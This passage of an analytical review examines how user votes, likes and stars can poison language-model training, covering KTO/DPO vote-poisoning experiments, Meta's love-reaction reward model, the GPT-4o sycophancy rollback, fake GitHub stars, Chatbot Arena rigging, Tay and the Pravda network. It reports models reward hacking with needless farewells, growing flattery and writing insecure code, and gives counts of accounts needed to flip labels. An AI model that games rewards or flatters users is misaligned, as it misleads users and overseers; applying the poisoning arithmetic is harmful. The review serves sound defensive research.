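| Votes on random choices | 51% | No clear effect |
| Votes on random choices, with the test question added to the prompt | 65% | No clear effect |
| Votes, trained with DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

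The increase from 5% to 51% is large, but random choice would also produce about 50%. The votes left the model with no clear preference about a falsehood it had previously rejected. It favored the falsehood only when the question was added, and then only moderately.

False financial news was easier to plant. The original model already chose the false headlines in 34% of tests, and 200 poisoned examples raised this to 80.7%. In another run, 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones still produced 73%. This run had half as many poisoned examples as the first and a tenth of the poison rate, yet the attack lost only a small part of its effect. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the count matters more than the rate, as it seems to for backdoors. They suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction and that votes on unrelated subjects do little to counteract them.

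In the third experiment, the votes favoured code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60% of its own solutions. This is the most worrying result, because users ask chatbots to write code far more often than to choose between two given statements. But the published examples of a poisoned conversation and of a test request concern the same website, so they don't show whether the flaw would spread to other programs.

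The model scored about as well after these attacks as before on a shortened version of MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the test did not reveal any of them.

### Weak effects on open questions

Invented facts and false news rarely appeared in the model's own answers. Hillel and colleagues trained the model on sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned, and it went back to its original answers every time, even with 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers.

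When the researchers wrote the plain question and the false answer directly into the data, 200 examples led to 93%. Feedback of this kind can therefore teach a model a false fact. But what the model learned from the contrived prompt does not seem to transfer to the ordinary question, since it mostly learned what to say when asked to choose at random. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough votes would close the gap. However, an attacker who has to supply more than half of all the feedback is not the single ordinary user they warn about.

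The code experiment didn't have this problem, probably because the model already knew both ways of writing the program and only had to switch from one to the other. This suggests that votes are most dangerous when a model already sometimes gives the bad answer to a plain question. The attacker can then upvote that answer without needing a special prompt, which comes close to adding the example directly to the training data.

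In the two-option test, DPO reached 11% and KTO between 51% and 65%, so it is hard to accept Hillel and colleagues' description of the effects as comparable. The description is more reasonable for open answers, where neither method had much effect with 200 poisoned examples. The results don't establish that DPO is safer. At the start of training, each answer in a DPO pair gets twice the gradient that an answer gets from a KTO vote, so the loss functions alone don't explain the difference. Settings such as the learning rate may have mattered more. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO.

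### From constructed logs to a live service

A program, not users, produced these votes by combining prepared questions and answers into training examples and labelling each one as approved or disapproved. The researchers checked separately that models give the false answers often enough, so an attacker could probably collect similar votes. But the developer would also choose which entries from a real log to use.

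Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe such a selection in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta had too many conversations to train on all of them. After filtering for privacy and safety, its developers grouped the remaining prompts by meaning and removed those that were too similar. They also limited any one character to 3% of the conversations. If hundreds of prompts all asked for a random choice between the same two claims, this selection would probably remove most of them. Hillel and colleagues tried several wordings of their prompt, but rewording may not be enough if the developer compares meanings.

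Sampling also weakens the argument that only the poison count matters. Suppose an attacker casts 200 of the 2 million votes that a service receives, and the developer trains on a random 100,000. The sample then includes ten of the attacker's votes on average. If the number of honest votes doubles and the sample stays the same size, that average falls to about five. The poison count in the sample depends on the attacker's share of all votes, so a larger service is harder to poison. A developer who trains on every vote doesn't get this protection, because honest votes on other subjects don't remove any of the attacker's.

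### Meta's reward model for love reactions

Meta's experiment used real votes on a live chatbot. Han and colleagues first looked for a kind of vote that goes with lasting satisfaction. Users who gave love reactions to ten percentage points more of the answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. This correlation may not be causal, since cheerful or enthusiastic people may both react more and stay longer.

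The researchers then trained a reward model with 8 billion weights to predict whether an answer would receive a love reaction. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and labeled answers without a reaction as negative. Because love reactions are so rare, the researchers increased the share of examples with one to 10%. Relative to an answer without a reaction, each love reaction, including any from a hired account, therefore counted about 111 times as much as in the raw data.

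*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that counting silence as disapproval produces a false negative whenever a satisfied user doesn't react. In Meta's data, users reacted to one message in a thousand, so most of the good answers probably had a negative label.

Even so, the reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Given one answer with a love reaction and one without, it scored the one with the reaction higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that Meta had measured when it tested those versions on users.

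The researchers then trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted love reactions. The first two rewards were based on annotators' judgements. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the love reward, then assigned real users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

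| | No love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% is a relative increase, from about 1,000 love reactions per million prompts to 1,280. The confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%. For the version with the lower weight, it runs from 0.7% to 19%, so the true gain could be close to zero.

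Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, so only differences between them matter. By the formula for pairwise comparisons, a difference of 0.25 points means that the helpfulness model would rate the first version's answer higher than the third version's about 56% of the time. This loss is noticeable, but smaller than the 16% figure suggests.

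Users would notice the change in tone most. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed almost the same. Love reactions increased most in role play, relationship advice and casual conversation.

### Farewells and other side effects of honest votes

The model also began to say goodbye for no reason. People tend to give a love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with love reactions, so the chatbot learned to write more of them. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

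Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, only for the version with the highest weight. But the version with the lower weight showed milder signs of the same behavior. The share of its answers with "bye" had also nearly tripled, and both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the first.

Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model trained on Love reactions gave low scores even to correct refusals. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the training data hardly helped. The researchers therefore did little filtering, left hostile conversations in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. A safety reward can penalise dangerous instructions, but it is unlikely to penalise a false claim about a water filter.

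The love reward would not catch such a claim either. The researchers found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, although users often reacted to answers they believed to be correct. This limits what an attacker can learn from the experiment. A reward model that mostly responds to tone may be bad at picking up a planted fact, but the researchers did not give it hundreds of votes that all supported the same fact.

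Flattery is another likely side effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can make a reward favour agreement with the user, and how training then makes the chatbot agree more. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Many honest users also vote for flattering answers, so dishonest votes meant to make a chatbot more flattering would be hard to pick out.

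A vote also covers the whole answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that current training methods mostly learn from such coarse signals, and proposes letting users mark the passages their feedback is about. If an answer contains nine useful sentences and one false one, a thumbs-up makes all ten more probable. Sincere users may therefore reinforce a false claim in an otherwise good answer without noticing.

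Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that feedback can come from an unrepresentative part of the population, and that KTO settles disagreements in favour of the majority. When 1% to 3% of users vote, KTO favours the majority of a small and probably unusual group. They add that people's preferences may adapt to the models they use, making later votes more alike.

### Signals other than votes

Meta's later work relied less on user votes. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the main reward came from trained annotators, because Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They built models to predict five signals, including love reactions, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They used only the predictions for thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help choose which of the model's own answers to train on. They consider the use of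 such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

Continued conversation has a different bias from love reactions, since it favours answers that keep people talking. It is also easy to fake, because an attacker only has to send another message. Ordinary users produce the same signal all the time, which makes false signals harder to recognise but also means they are mixed with far more honest data than false votes would be.

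*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* tests whether mouse and eye movements reveal what users think of an answer. These movements varied widely between people and depended strongly on the answer's length. A developer who trained on them without correcting for length might reward answers for their length.

### Coordinated groups of users

A group is harder to filter out than one person repeating a prompt, because it can spread its votes over many accounts and word its questions differently. When users coordinate changes to shared data to steer a model, researchers call it algorithmic collective action. Users may do this without malice, for example to correct a system that treats them badly.

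*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) studies several groups that try to influence the same model at once. It derives bounds on each group's success that the group can calculate knowing only part of what the others are doing. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and US census data that the groups had edited. The results don't apply directly to a chatbot that learns from votes.

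Coordination is rarely perfect. *Sync or Sink* (2025) notes that the first theoretical bounds assumed that all members of a group change their data in exactly the same way, and examines what happens when they don't. It also cites the economist Elinor Ostrom's observation that smaller, more uniform groups act together more easily. By that reasoning, a few dozen hired accounts with the same instructions could have more effect per vote than thousands of sincere supporters who each praise a slightly different answer.

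## Content selected because it was liked

To train language models, developers have used likes and votes on text written by people, as well as chatbot users' votes on text written by a model. Vote counts can determine whether a page enters the training data, which of two forum answers a reward model learns to prefer, or which code is considered good enough to train on. An attacker with enough accounts could therefore influence a model without writing any of its training text, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theory allows.

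### Votes as a filter

The best-known example is WebText, the training data for GPT-2. OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept those whose links had at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes (*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI, 2019). It took this as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, "whether educational or funny". The filter left 8 million pages.

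OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation of a public dataset modelled on WebText, lists the other steps. OpenAI removed duplicate addresses, Wikipedia articles and pages in languages other than English, and did further cleaning that it didn't disclose. None of these steps would remove a false page that three people liked because it was funny.

It is unclear whether any developer still uses such a threshold, but pages selected this way could make up only a small part of a modern training set. WebText's 40 gigabytes are roughly 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of Olmo 3's training mix. A developer could also train a quality classifier to recognise pages that resemble the liked ones. Votes would still influence the selection, but each would matter much less.

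### Votes as preference labels

Developers have continued to use forum votes as preference labels. An early description is in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic. The researchers took pairs of Reddit discussions and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used only communities that they believed had good data. They also scored answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the formula

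score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

Votes are attractive mainly because they are free. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, while the largest set of human comparisons they used for further training had 800,000. They subtracted each answer's downvotes from its upvotes, counted acceptance as one more upvote, and labelled the answer with the higher total as better. When they added a reward model trained on these pairs to their internal training process, scores on their own tests rose by 4% to 8%. Most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, so a major developer has tried forum votes in its own training, although not necessarily for a model it released.

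Researchers also still use Reddit votes. *PrefPalette* (2025) takes 10,000 pairs of comments from each of 680 Reddit communities, or 6.8 million pairs in total.

A reward model trained on forum votes seems to learn mostly what good answers have in common. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site, it did about as well on general tests as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. This makes it harder to predict what a model would learn from a few false votes about one product.

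### How many accounts an attacker needs

Suppose a developer admits pages with at least k net votes, and honest users have given a page s net votes, where s is below k. If each colluding account adds one vote, the attacker needs

k − s accounts.

An attacker needs three accounts to bring a page about the Tarnwick water filter to WebText's threshold of 3 if nobody else has voted on it. The account that posted the link can be one of the three if the site counts its vote. If honest users have voted the page down to −5, the attacker needs eight accounts.

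An attacker doesn't need more accounts to admit more pages. The same three accounts can admit 250 pages by casting 750 votes. They can also keep honest pages out by downvoting them. For example, if a laboratory report showing that the Tarnwick doesn't remove lead has exactly three net votes and no other post links to it, a single downvote excludes it.

For two ranked answers, suppose that the true answer leads by g net votes. An account that upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one reduces the lead by two, so reversing the order takes

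⌊g/2⌋ + 1 accounts,

where ⌊g/2⌋ is half of g, rounded down. One account can reverse a lead of one vote, and six can reverse a lead of ten. If the accounts only upvote, they need g + 1.

Some labelling rules make this harder. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) kept a Stack Exchange question only if one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. The table shows how many accounts it takes to reverse the label on a question with two answers, assuming each account votes on both answers and the rules use net votes.

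| Honest votes for the true and the false answer | Any lead counts | Lead of at least 30% | Rounded logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 and 40 | 31 | 40 | 50 |

The stricter rules only help with answers that have many votes. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes, and many have none.

Wang and colleagues considered dropping pairs with close scores because the votes might not distinguish the answers well enough. They found that pairs one or two votes apart trained a reward model about as well as pairs at least 11 votes apart, so they had no reason to drop close pairs for the sake of accuracy. But close pairs are the easiest to falsify. If a developer required a lead of at least 11 votes, reversing a one-vote lead would take six accounts instead of one. This requirement would also discard much of the data, because few answers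 have that many votes.

A less drastic option is to let the vote counts determine how strong a label is, so that a narrow lead can count for less than a wide one. *VPO* (2024) uses the scores of two Reddit comments to compute the probability that people prefer one to the other, and trains on that probability instead of a fixed label.

An attacker who asks the question also chooses which answer to accept. Accepting an answer adds one vote in Wang and colleagues' scoring, but under the 2021 formula it raises the score about as much as doubling the upvotes. If the seller of the Tarnwick asks about lead and accepts a false answer with five upvotes, that answer scores 4 under the 2021 formula, while a true answer with ten upvotes scores 3.

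These numbers are minimums, since websites restrict who can vote and remove votes that look suspicious. An attacker would need extra accounts to make up for votes the website removes before the developer copies the data.

### Stars on code

GitHub, where programmers share code, lets users give a project a star. *SantaCoder* (2023), from the open research project BigCode, tested stars as a mark of quality for training data. Filtering by stars made the models worse on every benchmark and in every programming language tested, so model developers have a reason to avoid this filter even if every star is genuine. As with Reddit votes, it is unclear whether any developers still use it.

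Fake stars are easy to buy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports that sellers usually offer them in batches of 50 or 100. The researchers searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each project within 30 days.

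The search flagged 6.0 million stars. To avoid accusing projects that had picked up a few fake stars by accident, the researchers kept only projects that had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fake stars, where these made up more than half of the project's new stars. The suspected fakes also had to exceed 10% of all the project's stars. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. Faking stars grew sharply in 2024, and in July of that year 16.66% of projects with at least 50 new stars had a suspected fake-star campaign.

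The researchers couldn't confirm that any particular star was fake, but two checks support the method. It found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign that used fake stars. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Most of the campaigns seem to have targeted people rather than language models. Many projects posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, probably to spread malware. About 84% were active for less than ten days, so a developer collecting code would have had little time to copy them.

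The method is also poorly suited to finding small purchases. It ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected fakes, whereas three votes were enough to get a page into WebText. If a developer sets a low threshold for including content, an attack could be large enough to meet it but too small for this kind of detector to find.

Fake stars may attract real ones, though not for long. He and colleagues found that a 1% increase in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% more after a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, past fake stars were associated with slightly fewer new real ones. These are correlations, and whatever leads a project's owner to buy stars may also make the project less attractive.

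### Rigged chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by users' votes. People ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulates an attacker who wants one model to rise. The attacker trains a program on each model's answers to 4,000 prompts so that it can recognise the unnamed models by their writing.

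The obvious strategy is to vote for the chosen model whenever it appears, which is in only 2/K of comparisons if the site picks pairs at random from K models, or 2% with 100 models. Votes between two other models can also help, for example by lowering a close rival, because the ranking formula fits all the models' scores together. In the simulation, strategies that used every comparison raised the chosen model further than voting only when it appeared. The targets were four older open models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has rigged the real ranking this way.

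The same votes can also affect training. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, so rigged votes could lead a developer to choose a worse reward model. If a developer trained on the votes directly, an attacker could use them to promote the Tarnwick without recognising which model wrote each answer.

### From bought likes to a trained model

None of these studies traces purchased likes through to a trained model's behaviour. He et al. measure fake stars but don't trace them into training data, and the Chatbot Arena simulation covers only the effect on the ranking.

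Baumgärtner and colleagues changed a model with 3,500 poisoned pairs, but they wrote the pairs straight into a dataset based on Reddit votes. Producing the same labels through voting would take 28,000 votes if four accounts voted on both answers in each pair. This is less than 1% of the 3.8 million stars in the suspected GitHub campaigns, so the number of votes alone doesn't rule out such an attack. The attacker would also have to post the answers on Reddit and keep the votes from being removed.

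Researchers also have an ethical reason not to buy votes. He et al. decided against buying stars for a test project because it would have funded the sellers and created spam. A safer experiment would change the vote counts in a private copy of a forum archive, apply a published labelling rule and train a model on the result. It would test everything except whether bought votes survive on the real website.

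### Training on popular posts

Selecting popular text might harm a model even when all the likes are genuine. Xing, Hong and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (October 2025, revised 2026), using posts from Twitter, now X. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental effects of too much trivial online content.

They compared posts of fewer than 30 tokens that had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes with posts of more than 100 tokens that had none. They continued pretraining four existing models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on 1.22 million tokens of these posts in various mixtures. They then trained each model on 5,000 example answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The original model was trained on the same example answers but no posts.

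| Measure | Original | 0% popular | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Score on tasks with long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmful compliance | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

The harmful compliance score is GPT-4o's rating of answers to harmful requests, converted to a 100-point scale, not the share of requests the model obeyed. The psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice personality test.

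With 20% popular posts, the model did about as well as with none. As that share rose further, its reasoning declined steadily, while its compliance with harmful requests jumped between 20% and 50% and hardly changed after that.

#### Popularity and length

The main comparison can't show whether likes or length caused the damage, because the popular posts were also much shorter. The researchers therefore ran separate comparisons, selecting posts by likes alone or by length alone. The table shows the difference in points between popular and unpopular posts, and between short and long posts.

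| Posts selected by | Reasoning | Long texts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, but length accounted for most of the increase in harmful compliance. The effects aren't additive, since selecting by both did less damage to reasoning than selecting by popularity alone.

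The damage to reasoning may come partly from the model learning to answer without reasoning first. Of the wrong answers from the model trained on short, popular posts, 74.8% came without any reasoning, compared with 29.8% for a model trained on short posts regardless of popularity. When the questions didn't call for written reasoning, accuracy on the harder ones fell by only 4.6 points, from 46.2% to 41.6%. Even after corrective training on 50,000 example answers instead of 5,000, accuracy with written reasoning remained 17.3 points below the original model's.

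#### Damage from any further training

Some scores also got worse when all the posts were unpopular. Psychopathy rose from 2.2 to 39.7, which is about half of the total increase, so the popular posts can't be responsible for that half.

Xing and colleagues also trained the model on the same amount of ordinary web text. Its reasoning accuracy fell to 66.6%, so 10.6 of the 20 points lost with popular posts could be a general effect of this kind of training. Popular posts lowered accuracy by 9.4 points more than web text did, so the researchers are right that the training procedure alone doesn't explain the whole decline, but this gap is smaller than the 14.9 points in their main comparison. Randomly chosen posts reduced accuracy to 66.8% and raised harmful compliance to 83.1, not far below the 88.8 for popular ones.

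The effect also depended on the learning rate. For long texts, cutting the rate to a tenth shrank the gap between popular and unpopular posts from 18.7 points to 4.3.

Llama 3 was the most sensitive of the four models. In the other three, training on popular posts rather than unpopular ones reduced reasoning accuracy by 3.9 to 6.7 points and raised harmful compliance by 1.2 to 16.8 points. Their psychopathy scores were 12.2 or lower after training on popular posts. Qwen3's score fell from 21.5 in the original model to 2.1, so the alarming personality result applies mostly to Llama 3.

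The researchers later trained a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on popular posts, and its accuracy on the harder science questions fell from 57.8% to 52.7%. They did not train the same model on other text for comparison, so part of the decline could again come from further training of any kind.

#### What an attacker could do with this

The researchers in this study trained the models only on the text of the posts, not the number of likes, so any effect of popularity must come from differences in what popular posts contain. For example, the short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the long, unpopular ones, and used "I" and "me" more often. Nobody was trying to poison a model, and the researchers bought no likes. Buying likes for a dull post wouldn't change its words, so it wouldn't make the post more harmful to train on.

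If developers followed the researchers' suggestion to screen training data by engagement, attackers could buy likes to get honest posts excluded. For example, if a developer removed short posts with more than 500 likes, the seller of the Tarnwick filter could buy enough likes for a customer's short warning about it to have the warning removed. The seller's own posts, with hardly any likes, would stay in the training data.

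## Cases from deployed systems

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers planted the poison themselves, so they knew what the model was trained on. With a commercial chatbot, outsiders usually see only its answers. To prove that a contributor poisoned one, they would need evidence that someone deliberately supplied the data, the developer trained on it, and this training changed the model's behaviour. None of the best-known cases clearly meets all three conditions.

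### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated a teenage girl. Within 16 hours, it had posted so many racist and sexist messages that the company took it offline. In its apology, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. Tay predates the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots.

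The sources of Tay's material are fairly clear. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built Tay's understanding of speech on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. After the launch, Twitter users sent Tay messages, and some users clearly wanted to make it offensive. It is much less clear what the system did with those messages.

Many of Tay's worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would repeat any words a user told it to, as Walker (2016) explained the day after the launch. A screenshot that leaves out the user's message makes such a post look like Tay's own opinion. Tay wrote other posts without being told what to say. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. It may have learned this from hostile users, but the answer could also have come from the public data that Microsoft started with.

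Microsoft advertised Tay as a chatbot that learned. The official website, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so that the experience could be "more personalized for you". One of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed much the same. But both descriptions are about adapting to the person in the conversation, which wouldn't let one user change what Tay told another. Snopes also reports that Tay edited the replies it received to form new sentences, so it could have repeated a troll's words to other users even if no weights changed.

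PromptRiskDB reproduces an entry on Microsoft's chatbot Tay from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry states that hostile users skewed Tay's dataset and that Tay then used offensive language to innocent users without prompting. If that is right, this was data poisoning. But Microsoft does not seem to have published a technical account that would confirm it, and an outside observer couldn't have told whether Tay had been retrained or was reusing stored sentences.

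### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The case of GPT-4o is good evidence that users' votes can affect a widely used chatbot, though nobody is known to have attacked it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

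The update added a reward signal to the training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks the votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

A simplified formula shows how an added signal can do this. Let the total reward for an answer be

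R = r + w · v

where r is the main reward, v is the reward based on votes, and w is the weight the developer gives to votes. Suppose a candid answer has r = 1.0 and v = 0.4, while a flattering one has r = 0.7 and v = 0.9. The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.6. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main reward still prefers candour.

How much of the flattery came from votes is unknown. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher training data. OpenAI wrote only that each change may have contributed, and it published no comparison of the model with and without the votes. Meta's experiment with love reactions is better evidence of cause and effect, because the three versions of its chatbot differed only in the weight of those reactions. Votes had probably influenced earlier versions of GPT-4o too. In its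 first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI mentioned them as a regular part of how it teaches its models and admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The faulty version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the preference that distorted the training also made the new version look like an improvement. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that decision wrong.

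A malicious version of this case would probably be harder to detect. The company noticed the flattery within days because it showed up in ordinary conversations. Hillel and colleagues used simulated votes to plant much narrower claims, which a trial with ordinary users would be unlikely to reveal because hardly anyone would ask about them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network has attracted more attention than any other suspected attempt to poison chatbots. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read these articles, since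 one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

This combination of huge output and tiny readership is the main reason to suspect that the articles are meant for machines. A second reason is that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan was describing his own strategy, and nobody has published a similar statement from TigerWeb. The network may also be aimed at search engines, or exist only to impress whoever pays for it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

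#### Two audits with different results

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces the full text. The auditors tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues, from the universities of Manchester and Bern, replied with a test of their own in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*.

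| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims | 13 questions, 5 of them based on NewsGuard's |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral, asking for yes or no |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 12.4% | 8% |

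The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between 33.6% and 5%. For example, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, and six repeated the false claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for its neutral, leading and malicious prompts, so all 151 false answers could have come from the 300 leading and malicious ones.

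The dates may also matter, because by 22 April NewsGuard's report had been online for more than six weeks, and a chatbot that searched the web could find its explanation of why several of the claims were false. All these percentages describe models from early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its coding scheme, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they identified it as disinformation. The complaint about the prompts is fair. The other two are less convincing, because NewsGuard explains its scoring in the report and counts an answer that identifies misinformation as a debunk. However, it also counts a false claim as repeated if the chatbot merely urges caution, which makes the total of repeated claims higher than it would be under a stricter rule.

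#### Data voids

The reply's main argument concerns data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject has to use whatever it finds. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, 14 responded to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO troops are fighting in Ukraine, linked to the network. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful manipulation would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

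That doesn't follow, because poisoning should also work best where there is little honest text, so the network could have succeeded on rare subjects and failed on common ones. Alyukov and colleagues argue more convincingly that the network isn't deliberately exploiting data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. But bulk publishing can still fill those voids without targeting them.

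The reply also leaves most of the false answers unexplained. Only four of the 21 cited a link to the network as support. The false answers and the links came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to the network, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links. Gemini may have found the claims on other websites, made them up or learned them in training, and the test can't show which.

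The sample is also effectively smaller than 416 answers, because the researchers put the same 13 questions to each of four chatbots eight times, and three of the chatbots gave almost identical answers each time. Only three of the questions concerned well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and do not rule out other explanations.

#### Why the audits don't show an effect on training

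Both audits used chatbots that could search the web, so a link to a Pravda article shows only that the search found it. One chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump and cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. The chatbot almost certainly did not learn the story from that article in training, because its developer would have had to collect the article, train on it and release the model within those two weeks.

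In its summary, NewsGuard appropriately describes the target as "retrieved data", but it also claims that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The audit found links to 92 different articles, about 0.003% of that number.

Pravda articles could still affect training. If the articles average 500 tokens, a year's output is 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.03% of Olmo 3's training mix. In *Computational Propaganda*, a poison rate of 0.001% was enough to change small models' preferences before instruction tuning. But many of the Pravda articles are translations or copies of one another, and curation would remove some of them.

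The network's articles may also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited the network's sites. A developer who blocked every Pravda site could still train on a claim that an editor had copied into a Wikipedia article. DFRLab also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, but that content could have come from search rather than from training.

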